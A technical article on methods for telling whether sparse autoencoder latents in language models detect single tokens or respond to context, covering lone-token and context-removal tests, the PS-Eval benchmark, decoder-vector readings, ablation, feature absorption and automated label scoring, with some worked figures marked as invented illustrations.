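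One set of four sentences proves little, because a sentence about a canoe and a sentence about a cheque differ in more than topic. The test needs many sets, with different sentences and replacement words. Most published tests cover only some of the four combinations of token and context. For example, tests of supposed "reasoning" latents insert cue words into unrelated text or paraphrase reasoning without those words.

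### One token at a time

The test that needs the least compute removes the context. A researcher feeds the model the marker that opens a text, followed by one token, and records which latents fire on that token. Repeating this for GPT-2's whole vocabulary takes about 50,000 two-token inputs and gives an estimate of the "token only" activation for every latent and every token.

This test produced the figures from Dooms and Wilhelm given earlier for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where 76% of the latents activate on at least one token presented alone. For 66% of those latents, at least one such token matches what the latent responds to in longer text. The other 34% activate on some tokens in isolation and on different ones in running text.

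A latent can match without being a token detector. The token-in-context latent in the table above has an activation of 1 on "bank" alone and also fires on "bank" in longer text, so it would match just as well as the pure detector. The 66% criterion is especially lenient, because a latent that fires on two hundred lone tokens meets it if even one of them is right. A more informative measure would be the activation on the lone token divided by the activation on the same token in the latent's top examples. This ratio is 1 for the token detector, 1/8 for the token-in-context latent and 0 for the contextual one.

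The 24% of latents that no single token activates are candidates for contextual latents. Dooms and Wilhelm also tried the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens. A minority of the layer's latents responded to none of them, and they judged these latents to have more interesting meanings. The size of this minority is unclear because the paper gives 24% as the share that no single token activates, while the forum version gives about 24% as the share that no short sequence activates. Both can be true only if almost every latent that responds to a short sequence also responds to some single token.

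A latent that does not fire on lone tokens does not necessarily need a particular context, since it may only fire further into a text. Conversely, a latent that tracks distance from the start of the text could fire on all 50,000 lone tokens, regardless of what they are. Dooms and Wilhelm warn that a latent's tendency to fire at certain positions can distort the test in either direction.

The type of SAE matters as well, because a TopK SAE activates a fixed number of latents even when the input contains very little information. Dooms and Wilhelm trained TopK SAEs with 12,288 latents, 30 of them active at each position. If 50,257 lone tokens each activate 30 latents, the average latent fires on about 123 of them, so nearly every working latent could count as "activated by some token". The RES-JB autoencoders behind the 76% figure don't activate a fixed number of latents, but weak activations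 are a problem there too. A weak activation means that the input vector is not very similar to the latent's encoder weights, and the latent may have fired by chance. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore advise setting a minimum activation, and in their comparison of SAE widths they counted only activations above 5.

### Taking the context away step by step

Between a lone token and a full passage there are many intermediate lengths, and the activation at each shows how much context a latent needs. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this for the neurons of a small six-layer language model. Their program takes one of a neuron's strongest examples and finds the position $e$ where the activation peaks. It cuts everything before that token and then puts earlier tokens back one at a time, nearest first, until the text from position $s$ to $e$ satisfies

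$$\frac{a(x_s, \ldots, x_e)}{a(x_1, \ldots, x_e)} \ge 0.5$$

where $a$ is the activation at the last token. In other words, it looks for the shortest stretch of text that gives at least half of the original activation.

The program then replaces each remaining earlier token with a padding token and measures how far the activation falls. It uses a second language model to generate likely substitutes for the tokens that matter, and keeps those that still give at least half the activation. The resulting diagram shows the words a neuron fires on and the words that have to come before them. One early neuron, for example, fires on "except" when it follows one of a few particular words. Building diagrams for all 18,432 neurons took about 48 hours on one graphics processor.

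Dooms and Wilhelm applied the first step to SAE latents. For each latent's top example, they recorded the shortest ending that produced any activation and the shortest that came within 90% of the maximum. In layer 5 of GPT-2 small, a few tokens were always enough to produce some activation, but some latents in layer 10 needed more.

The choice of threshold changes the result, so it is better to plot the whole curve. These invented figures show the activation on the same final token as more of the preceding text returns:

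| Latent | No earlier tokens | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Short-phrase | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Token-in-context | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Contextual | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8 |

The token-in-context latent needs no earlier tokens to activate, so it looks like a token detector if any activation counts. But it needs up to 20 earlier tokens to reach half its maximum activation, and up to 100 to reach 90%. The curve of required context against activation threshold clearly distinguishes it from a token detector.

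However, the last two rows are too similar for any threshold to separate them reliably. Removing context leaves the final token in place, so it can't show whether the latent needs that token. To test this, the researcher has to keep the 100 earlier tokens and change the last one. The contextual latent should stay at about 8, and the token-in-context latent should drop to 0.

Replacing earlier tokens one at a time has a different weakness, which appears when several tokens carry the same information. In a long French passage, a latent for French text would keep its activation after each replacement, because the remaining words still identify the language. The result would wrongly suggest that none of the earlier tokens matters. *Neuron to Graph* makes this error less likely by first cutting the text down to the shortest stretch that keeps the activation high enough, which leaves few redundant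 clues.

### Keeping the word and changing its meaning

An ambiguous word lets a test change the context while keeping the token the same. PS-Eval, the benchmark that Minegishi and colleagues built from their 1,112 sentence pairs, does this with target words that are each a single token in GPT-2. In 556 pairs, the target word has different meanings, as "space" does in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether" and "The space between his teeth". In the other 556, it has the same meaning, as "space" does in "They stopped at an open space in the jungle" and the sentence about teeth.

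Minegishi and colleagues add a phrase to each sentence, in this case "The space means", and read the SAE at the repeated word, which comes after all the words that settle the meaning. They find the latent with the highest activation there and check whether it is the same for both sentences of the pair. This gives a two-by-two table, known as a confusion matrix. The counts below are for a public SAE for GPT-2 small, worked out from the scores in the paper:

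| | Same meaning (556 pairs) | Different meaning (556 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same strongest latent | 523 true positives | 345 false positives |
| Different strongest latent | 33 false negatives | 211 true negatives |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same strongest latent (523 of 556, or 0.94). Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different strongest latents (211 of 556, or 0.38). Precision is the share of pairs with the same strongest latent that also have the same meaning (0.60). Accuracy is the share of all pairs classified correctly (0.66, compared with 0.5 for guessing), and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall (0.73).

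The strongest latent is the same in 62% of the pairs where the word changes meaning. The results for two other public SAEs are worse. For Gemma 2 2B, the strongest latent is the same in 74% of same-meaning pairs and 70% of different-meaning pairs, so meaning makes hardly any difference. The figures for Pythia 70M are 72% and 68%.

Wider SAEs do somewhat better. In layer 4 of GPT-2 small, accuracy rises from 0.60 for an SAE eight times as wide as the model's activations to 0.67 for one 64 times as wide, then levels off.

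Specificity is the measure that rises from about layer 6, but a random SAE also does better on it than on the other measures. If the strongest of 24,576 latents were picked at random for each sentence, two sentences would share it about once in 24,576 pairs, so specificity would be almost perfect and recall almost zero. (The paper gives a much smaller probability, but this does not affect its conclusion.) A rise in specificity can therefore mean that latents separate meanings better, or only that the strongest latent varies more from sentence to sentence. Between layers 4 and 6, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81 and accuracy at the same width falls slightly, from 0.66 to 0.64, which suggests that the second explanation accounts for at least part of the rise.

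The paper also ranks activation functions by F1 score, with ReLU first, JumpReLU second and TopK third. (One caption in its appendix puts JumpReLU first, which the tables contradict.) F1 has the opposite bias to specificity. An SAE with one detector per word, and nothing that responds to meaning, would have the same strongest latent in every pair. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5, for an F1 score of 0.67. It is more informative to compare how often the strongest latent is the same in the two kinds of pair. For layer 4, this can be worked out from the published scores:

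| Activation function | F1 | Same latent, same meaning | Same latent, different meaning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.76 | 90% | 47% | 43 points |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 0.67 | over 99% | over 99% | 0 points |
| TopK, $k = 384$ | 0.66 | 62% | 27% | 35 points |

JumpReLU comes second only because its strongest latent is almost always the same. This TopK SAE distinguishes meanings far better despite its lower F1 score, although TopK SAEs with 192 or 96 active latents show a difference of less than ten points. Even ReLU's lead is uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports an accuracy of 0.66 for what seems to be the same SAE, which implies a difference of only about 32 points.

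The ranking is also weak evidence about the SAEs now in common use. The ReLU version averaged 531 active latents per token, compared with 50 in the *Qwen-Scope* autoencoder. By default, Minegishi and colleagues trained their SAEs on sentences from the dataset that supplied the test pairs. When they trained on general web text instead, recall rose and precision fell.

The template may make the senses look less distinct than they are. Both inputs end in the same few tokens, and the last three tokens nearly determine an activation in GPT-2 small. The target word has also usually appeared once before, so a latent that responds to repeated words could be the strongest in both inputs.

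PS-Eval's most serious limitation is that it uses only the strongest latent. If a detector for "space" has an activation of 9 in both sentences, while a latent for astronomy has an activation of 7 in one and a latent for gaps has an activation of 7 in the other, the SAE has separated the meanings, but the pair counts as a failure. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) suggests that this matters. It breaks down a language model's score for a word into contributions from sparse features, then picks the eight features whose contributions best distinguish each sense in a set of training sentences. In new sentences, the group with the largest total contribution indicated the right sense 80% to 92% of the time, depending on the model. This isn't a direct rerun of PS-Eval, because the method explains output scores and uses labelled examples to choose the features, but it shows that groups of features can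 carry information about meaning that a single feature may miss.

How well an SAE separates the senses of a word also depends on its training. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a latent for Gemma 2 9B that responds to both baked cookies and browser cookies. An SAE with a different training objective had a separate latent for each, so the model's activations did contain the information needed to tell the two senses apart.

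### Adding a different word with the same meaning

PS-Eval fills in only half of the crossed test, because the word is present in every sentence. When the strongest latent changes with the meaning, the new one could be a contextual latent or a token-in-context latent. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, added the missing half by using synonyms. They took 407 ambiguous words from a collection of texts with human labels for word senses, and compared pairs of sentences that share the word, the meaning, both or neither. Their main measurements cover neurons in nine language models. For each kind of pair, they calculated the average similarity $S$ between the neuron activations at the two target words, and then the ratio

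$$R = \frac{S_{\text{word only}} - S_{\text{meaning only}}}{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{neither}}}$$

In all nine models, sharing a word made the activations more similar than sharing a meaning did. If the two effects simply add up, the word accounts for $(1+R)/2$ of their total. In GPT-2, $R$ falls from 0.74 to 0.29 across the layers, so the word's share falls from 87% to about 65%. In Llama 2 70B, the average $R$ is 0.45, so the word's share is a little over 70%.

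The assumption that the effects are additive is not entirely safe. Ait Hou and Hwa report an interaction of less than 0.04 and call it small, but in Llama 2 70B the range from "neither" to "both" is only about 0.09. Most of the models also process text from left to right, so the test will underestimate the effect of meaning when only later text makes a word's meaning clear.

Ait Hou and Hwa also looked at public SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M. They call a latent sense-blind if its average activations for the two meanings of a word differ by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of active latents were sense-blind, depending on the model and layer, and an SAE with four times as many latents gave nearly the same result.

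They interpret these latents as representing a word form, but the criterion doesn't require a latent to prefer one word to another. Their main example, latent 5132 in a GPT-2 SAE, is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fires on 47.5% of all inputs. Unlike a word detector, it would probably have a similar activation in all four cells of the crossed test. Neuronpedia describes the latent as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, and these results do show that the label is bad.

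The percentage could also be too low, because the dataset guarantees only five sentences per meaning. With five, a latent that ignores meaning would exceed the half-standard-deviation limit by chance about 45% of the time. The 18% to 36% is therefore best read as evidence that many latents ignore a word's meaning, rather than as a count of token detectors.

### Side effects of an edit

An edit nearly always changes more than the intended property. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured this with 1,000 prompts and 27 SAEs for eight language models. They kept a target passage fixed and changed the text around it in ways that should not affect the request's meaning, such as adding an irrelevant sentence, wrapping the prompt in a new format, or altering punctuation or a word nearby. They looked for latents whose activation at an unchanged token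 repeatedly shifted in the same direction.

In all 27 SAEs, irrelevant context and new formats affected these latents more than the small local edits did. The published figures imply an effect about three times as large on average. The measure deliberately selects the latents that respond most, so a typical latent may be less sensitive. Still, the result shows that a drop in activation after a change of context doesn't prove that a latent follows the property the researcher had in mind.

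Shortening a text moves the remaining tokens closer to the start. In many models, attention heads attend to the very first position when there is nothing useful elsewhere. The activation there contains a few enormous values and carries little information about the token. Dooms and Wilhelm therefore keep the opening marker in the lone-token test, which puts the token in second position. That position is much closer to normal, though still rare in the SAE's training data, so it also helps to test the token after several short, unrelated phrases. In tests that remove context, replacing the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length keeps the token in its original position.

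Unnatural wording is another problem. Replacing "bank" with "cheque" in a river context gives "The canoe drifted towards the cheque", and a latent could react to the strangeness of the sentence. Substitutes to which a language model assigns high probability, as in *Neuron to Graph*, avoid this. However, they are often close in meaning to the original, so a latent that acts as a lookup table for river words may fire on them too. Naturally occurring sentences are safer where they exist. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), for instance, compares the latents that fire on the same word in its slang and literal senses, in three languages.

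Top-activating examples are a poor starting point for edits because they were selected for their high activations, so almost any change will lower the activation. Suppose the activation on "bank" drops from 8 to 1 when a passage about rivers is rewritten to be about money. The researcher should also reword the original passage while keeping the word "bank" and the topic of rivers. If the activation in that version is 5, only the drop from 5 to 1 is evidence that the latent depends on the topic.

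## What the decoder vector and ablation reveal

The tests so far examine what makes a latent fire, but what it does when it fires depends on its decoder vector. Of two latents that fire on "Manhattan", one might represent the word itself and the other the words likely to follow it. Researchers can look for such differences by comparing the decoder vector with the model's vectors for tokens, or by removing the latent's contribution from the model's activations and running the remaining layers.

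### Two ways to read a decoder vector

A language model has two vectors for each token $v$. The embedding $e(v)$ represents the token when the model reads it, and the output vector $u(v)$ serves to predict it. Multiplying the final activation by $u(v)$ gives the token's logit, the model's score for $v$ as the next token. The decoder vector $d_i$ of latent $i$ has the same length as both, which allows two comparisons:

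$$\text{similarity} = \frac{d_i \cdot e(v)}{\lVert d_i \rVert\,\lVert e(v) \rVert}, \qquad \text{promotion} = d_i \cdot u(v)$$

The first measure is a cosine, which is close to 1 when the latent's decoder vector points in nearly the same direction as the input embedding of $v$. The second, the logit lens, estimates how much the latent would raise the logit of $v$ if later layers left its contribution unchanged. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Bloom and Lin, 2024) summarises each latent's logit-lens scores by their standard deviation, skewness and kurtosis across the vocabulary. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores, as they would for a latent that promotes only a handful of words.

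In GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues compared each latent's decoder vector with the embedding of the token that activates the latent most. The average cosine was 0.67 for single-token latents and 0.39 for the others. The logit lens ranked that same token first for 89% of single-token latents and 12% of the others. The filter that selected the single-token latents uses only activations, so their decoder vectors are good independent evidence that they represent a token's identity. But the cosine and logit lens results hardly count as separate evidence, because GPT-2 uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to predict them. A decoder vector that points towards a token's embedding therefore also promotes that token.

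The cosine of 0.39 is surprisingly high, since two random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. The other latents therefore also point substantially towards their top tokens. Many of them are probably token detectors that the strict filter left out, such as those for word fragments.

Cho and colleagues also report that the decoder vectors of single-token latents in the first layer are 4.7 times more tightly clustered than those of other latents, with an average pairwise cosine of 0.103 compared with 0.022. These cosines correspond to angles of 84 and 89 degrees, so even the single-token vectors are close to perpendicular to each other. If token embeddings share a direction, decoder vectors that point along them will share it too, which could explain the difference. The ratio ranges from 2.1 at the loosest of the filter settings compared earlier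 to 5.2 at the strictest.

Some models have different vectors for reading and predicting tokens, and there the two readings can disagree completely. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, used the logit lens on decoder vectors and compared encoder weights with embeddings. The second comparison shows which tokens tend to switch a latent on:

$$\text{recognition} = w_i \cdot e(v)$$

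Here $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$. A reading counted as meaningful if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and embeddings and the scores peaked on a few tokens.

In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate vectors for input and output tokens, almost no latents in early layers passed on the decoder side, while more than half did in the last layer. On the encoder side, a very high share passed in the first layers and a negligible share after the first third of the layers. A word detector in an early layer of Llama can therefore look meaningless through the logit lens, even though its encoder weights identify the word. In the Gemma 2 models, which use the same vectors for input and output, the two sides gave similar results. The exact shares depend on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer, but on the decoder side, other cut-offs barely changed the shapes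 of the curves.

### Deleting single-token latents

The decoder vector gives only a prediction of what a latent does. To measure its effect, Cho and colleagues removed one latent at a time from the model's activation wherever it was active:

$$x_t' = x_t - z_i(t)\,d_i$$

They then ran the later layers and recorded the change in the logit of the latent's own token $v$:

$$\Delta_i = \text{logit}_{\text{ablated}}(v) - \text{logit}_{\text{original}}(v)$$

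The average covers every active position in 4,096 texts of 128 tokens. For comparison, they removed randomly chosen latents from the same SAE whose average activation was within a factor of two. A statistical test in each layer asked whether the single-token latents lowered the logit more than the controls did, with a correction for the large number of tests. They did in 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE:

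| Model and SAEs | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in logit | Latents whose token keeps its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma 3 1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
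| Llama 3.1 8B, LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B, LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

The effects are consistent but mostly tiny. A change of −0.0024 lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. Cho and colleagues describe the latents as causally necessary, but most of these effects are too small to support that claim.

The logit at a position scores a candidate for the next token. When the latent for "Manhattan" fires on "Manhattan", the ablation experiment therefore measures how strongly the model predicts a second "Manhattan" immediately afterwards, even though the word rarely appears twice in a row. A drop in that score doesn't show that the model no longer represents the word, or that it has become worse at predicting what usually follows.

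The controls also have a weakness, because they are measured at positions where the single-token latent fires but, as described, don't have to be active there. Removing an inactive latent changes nothing, so the controls' near-zero effect is partly expected from any sparse set of latents. Liu and Deng used a stricter comparison, with controls that fire at the same position and have decoder vectors of the same length. On each latent's strongest example, removing a latent with a coherent set of promoted tokens changed the logit of its top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls.

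### Early and late deletions

In Gemma 2 2B, deleting latents in later layers affects the output more. With the Gemma Scope SAEs, the average drop in the token's logit grows from 0.020 in the first quarter of the layers to 0.262 in the last quarter. Early deletions disturb the layers that follow more than late ones do, by a factor of 4 to 16 in total in the two smaller Gemma models. Cho and colleagues conclude that early latents supply information to later layers, while late latents shape the output directly.

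That is plausible, but the second comparison is weak evidence for it. In a 26-layer model, a latent in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it and one in the last quarter has about three, so the total would fall by a factor of about seven even if deletions disturbed every later layer equally.

The pattern also fails in Llama 3.1 8B, where the average drop is largest in layer 1, at 1.83, and shrinks to 0.11 by layer 30. One likely reason is that the latents in this experiment were chosen because their decoder vectors resemble a token's embedding. In Gemma, such a vector also promotes the token, so deleting the latent in a late layer lowers the token's logit almost directly, but in Llama, a vector that resembles the embedding doesn't necessarily promote the token.

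### How much the selection builds in

The same search raises a doubt about the main result. If no later layer intervened, and leaving aside the model's final rescaling step, the change in the logit would be

$$\Delta_i \approx -z_i\,d_i \cdot u(v)$$

In a model where $u(v) = e(v)$, choosing latents that have a high cosine with $e(v)$ amounts to choosing latents whose removal lowers the logit of $v$.

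Cho and colleagues tested whether similarity to the embedding alone produces the drop by looking for other latents whose decoder vectors are equally similar to the same embedding. Few exist. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a typical single-token latent has at most two candidates within 0.02 of its cosine similarity, and in the four Llama layers they examined it has none. They found matches in five layers of Gemma 2 2B and used them as controls. The controls had a median effect near zero (+0.00004), compared with −0.0032 for the single-token latents, and the difference was significant in four of the five layers. This suggests that similarity alone doesn't produce the drop, unless the controls were inactive.

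They also compared each single-token latent with the five nearest candidates, however far away. In layer 1 of Llama, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token latents and 1.32 for these controls. The controls therefore had more than two-thirds of the effect, even though their decoder vectors were much less similar to the embedding. In layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B, the average drops were 0.475 and 0.035. The selection therefore seems to explain little of the result in late Gemma layers, but there is no adequate control for Llama.

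### Moving a finding from one SAE to another

The last column of the table is the basis for the paper's claim that a latent's role depends on its SAE family. After each deletion, Cho and colleagues applied the logit lens to the activation at that layer and checked where the latent's token ranked among all tokens. They counted the rank as recovered if it was no worse than twice its original value, with an allowance for tokens near the top. The rank recovered for 62% to 71% of latents in most of the Gemma SAEs and for 96% to 98% in LlamaScope. They infer that LlamaScope latents are redundant, because other latents in the same layer still represent the token.

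The contrast may have a simpler explanation. LlamaScope ran only on Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model built on it, so the comparison is also between models. About 60% of the single-token latents in Llama 3.1 8B are in its first six layers, where, as Liu and Deng showed, the logit lens reveals little about decoder vectors. If the lens ranks a token 20,000th before the deletion, any rank up to 40,000th afterward counts as recovery, so high recovery may mean only that the token already ranked low. The median logit drop in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.37, is also by far the largest in the table, which would be odd if other latents made up for the loss.

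Comparisons within one model are more convincing. Cho and colleagues matched 627 pairs of latents for the same token in the Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs of two Gemma models. Recovery was similar (66% and 68%), but the BatchTopK latents disturbed later layers nearly twice as much. Individual pairs can differ far more. In layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, deleting the latent for "al" (as in "et al.") changes the logit by −0.38 in one SAE and −2.72 in the other.

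The sparsity setting also matters. In four TopK SAEs of the same width for the same layer, the average drop shrinks from 0.152 with 25 active latents per token to 0.036 with 100, probably because more latents share each token's contribution. Three JumpReLU SAEs with different sparsity showed no such trend. An ablation result therefore applies only to the SAE it was measured on, and a researcher who switches to another has to repeat the experiment, even for a simple word detector.

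### When a word latent carries more than the word

A latent can respond to a single word and still represent a broader property of that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* while looking for latents that represent a word's first letter. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "dog has the first letter:", preceded by solved examples, and trained a linear classifier to identify the letter from the activation at the word. They then looked for latents that also identified the letter.

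In a layer 3 SAE, latent 6510 appears to detect words that start with S. It fires on most of them but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires there instead, and it looks like a pure word detector, since it responds to "short", "SHORT" and other variants. To see which latent supplies the letter, Chanin and colleagues measured the logit of the correct letter $y$ minus the average over the other letters:

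$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{25}\sum_{l \ne y} g[l]$$

Removing latent 1085 lowered this score far more than removing any other latent. Its decoder vector has a cosine of 0.12 with the classifier's "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on its own words, so it adds a similar amount of the direction. When the researchers removed that direction from latent 1085's decoder vector and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The latent for "short" therefore supplies the information that the word starts with S.

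This is feature absorption, as Chanin and colleagues named it, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose the activation at "short" is the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for the initial S and one for the word itself. Two separate latents would each have an activation of 1, for a total penalty of $2\lambda$. A single latent that points halfway between the two vectors reconstructs the same activation with a value of $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about $1.41\lambda$. Under the TopK rule, it fills one of the $k$ available slots instead of two. Either way, training favors an SAE whose S latent does not activate on "short".

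A toy experiment produced the same pattern. When four properties occurred independently, an SAE learned one latent for each. When the researchers made the second property occur only with the first, the first latent stopped firing whenever the second property was present, and the second latent's decoder vector became a mixture of both properties' directions.

To count cases of absorption in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words where the classifier identifies the letter but none of the main latents for that letter activate. Such a word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest ablation effect has a clearly larger effect than the next one and a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the classifier's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed words divided by the number of words the classifier gets right. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, and was more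 common in wider and sparser SAEs.

The absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it misses cases where several latents share the direction or the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then moved the letter information to the end of the prompt. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a version based on how much of the classifier's direction a latent supplies, so it can also measure partial absorption. The paper also extends the test from letters to families of concepts.

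Latent 1085 would correctly count as a token detector on every test described so far, because the current token determines when it fires. But "the word 'short'" doesn't fully describe what it contributes. The experiment also doesn't show a word latent absorbing information about context, because a word's first letter is a property of the token.

In theory, absorption of this kind requires the broader property to be present whenever the narrower one is. A word that occurs only in French text meets this condition for "text in French". The word "wait" would meet it for corrections only if it almost never appeared outside corrections in the SAE's training text. Absorption would also make a contextual latent fail to fire on particular words, and a researcher could mistake these gaps for spurious localization.

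### Reading a latent by the predictions it changes

Token-in-context latents are often easier to understand from their effects. For example, the latents for "the" each promote different nouns. Bricken and colleagues found these latents in a one-layer model, where effects are especially easy to read. Their SAE works on the last block before the output, so each decoder vector translates almost directly into changes in logits. If these latents serve to promote particular nouns, then in the crossed test, replacing "the" with "each" should preserve some of the activation, because the same nouns could follow. Replacing it with a word that cannot precede a noun should remove the activation.

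Ordinary word detectors can also promote a word other than the one they detect. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows a latent that fires strongly on "primary". Adding a large multiple of its decoder vector to the model's activations made the model repeat the word "school". The latent's main effect is on the word that often follows its trigger, so measuring the logit for "primary" would miss it.

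In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) examined how often triggers and effects match by comparing two descriptions of each of 100 Gemma Scope latents, one based on the examples that activate the latent most and one on the tokens it promotes. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of the latents. For 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept than the examples, and for another 23% the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together. The sample included only descriptions that had passed tests on both input and output, so agreement among all latents may well be lower.

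### Effects that no list of tokens describes

In the middle of a deep model, a latent's main effect may be on later layers rather than on the output. Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the weights that determine which positions the next layer's attention heads read from. Some vectors strongly affect where a position reads from, and others affect how likely later positions are to read from it. By the median in each set of tests, removing latents of the first type changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a matched control. For the second type, the ratio ranged from 9 to 37. Such latents can have a precise function without promoting any recognisable word. *Query Lens* extends the logit lens to contributions that pass through later parts of the model, to capture some of these effects.

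A latent's effect can also change with the text, even though its decoder vector is fixed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes across all logits. They used three SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of the latents came from tasks such as copying the word that followed an earlier sequence of random words, and were active in at least 90% of examples, regardless of the words.

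Ablation clearly shows that the model uses these latents. In a task where the model had to learn arbitrary labels for words, removing nine of them from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active latents left it at 94% on average. Yet only 3 of the 239 latents selected across the tasks and SAEs changed the logits in a consistent direction. That makes sense if the latents help with copying or lookup, because the right answer is a different word each time.

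Latents for the country a city is in behaved only somewhat more regularly. Of the 10,632 with enough data, 25 had one consistent direction, but between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects confined to a few directions. Most of the rest fitted none of the patterns Hoang and colleagues tested for. The logit lens gives each latent a single fixed list of promoted tokens, so it can describe few of these effects well. An incoherent list is therefore not evidence that a latent is meaningless or that it responds only to a word.

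Activation statistics such as the token share and entropy can't establish what a latent does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded activations and outputs generally don't determine the effect of an intervention that moves the activation in a direction the recorded texts don't cover. Two models could behave identically on all the recorded texts and still respond differently to the intervention. A larger sample covers more directions, however, and the paper's experiments used groups of at most eleven prompts.

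A researcher with access to the model can estimate the effect of an ablation from the gradient, which measures how sensitive an output $F$ is to each number in the activation. For one position, the estimate is

$$\Delta F \approx -z_i\,d_i \cdot \nabla F$$

In four models, this correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91% to 97% of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from the correlation between activation and output were right in only 17% to 35%. That is worse than guessing, partly because the correlations used only the last position of each prompt, so a latent that never fired there got a prediction of zero, which counted as wrong.

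In one example, which Guo and colleagues chose after seeing the overall results, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent ranked first by a measure of association hardly changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.35 to 0.40. The gradient predicted both results, but it is reliable only for small changes. When the researchers steered with five times a latent's highest recorded activation, the prediction was in most cases off by more than half the actual effect.

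## Why automatic explanations miss the difference

An SAE can have a million latents, too many to run a crossed test or an ablation on each, so most published labels are automatic explanations. A language model reads some of a latent's activating examples and writes a short description. A language model then uses the description to predict where the latent fires, and the accuracy of these predictions is the label's score. A concept label on a word detector often gets a high score when it should get a low one, mainly because of the text that researchers choose as counterexamples.

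### From examples to a score

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes the open-source pipeline that Heap and colleagues later used. Paulo and colleagues ran SAEs over 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave 40 passages to Llama 3.1 70B, marking the activating tokens and listing their activations. Labelling a million latents this way would cost about $200. Each passage was only 32 tokens long, so they expected poor labels for latents that are active over longer contexts.

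The traditional way to score a label is simulation, in which a language model predicts the activation at every token from the label alone, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues introduced scores that need less by treating the label as a yes/no classifier. In detection, a judge model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the latent. Fuzzing marks some tokens in each passage, and the judge decides whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile of activation strength, and 100 non-activating ones, so guessing would get half of them right.

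Paulo and colleagues note that a label naming the right token but not the context can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially if the token is common. For example, a latent might fire on "the" in mathematical prose but be labeled "the word 'the'". If "the" fills one position in twenty, about 81% of random 32-token passages contain it. The judge would wrongly accept all of these, so the label would score only about 60% on detection.

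The same mistake barely lowers the score when the word is rarer. EleutherAI's *Open Source Automated Interpretability for Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) discusses a latent that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". If one random passage in a hundred contains "stop", the label "the word 'stop'" scores 99.5%, even though it omits the condition that makes this a short-phrase latent.

### A concept label on a one-word latent

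The opposite mistake is to give a word detector a concept label. Suppose a latent fires on every "nasty" and on nothing else, but its label is "describing bad or unpleasant things". The judge accepts 97 of the 100 activating passages, because things that people call nasty are usually unpleasant. The 100 random passages are about football results, recipes and software licences. Ten of them describe something unpleasant, and the judge wrongly accepts those.

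Now replace the random passages with 100 that describe unpleasant things in other words, such as "The milk had curdled and smelled foul". The judge wrongly accepts 95 of them. These invented figures give the following scores:

| Label | Score with random negatives | Score with close negatives |
|---|---|---|
| "describing bad or unpleasant things" | 93.5% | 51% |
| "the word 'nasty'" | 100% | 100% |

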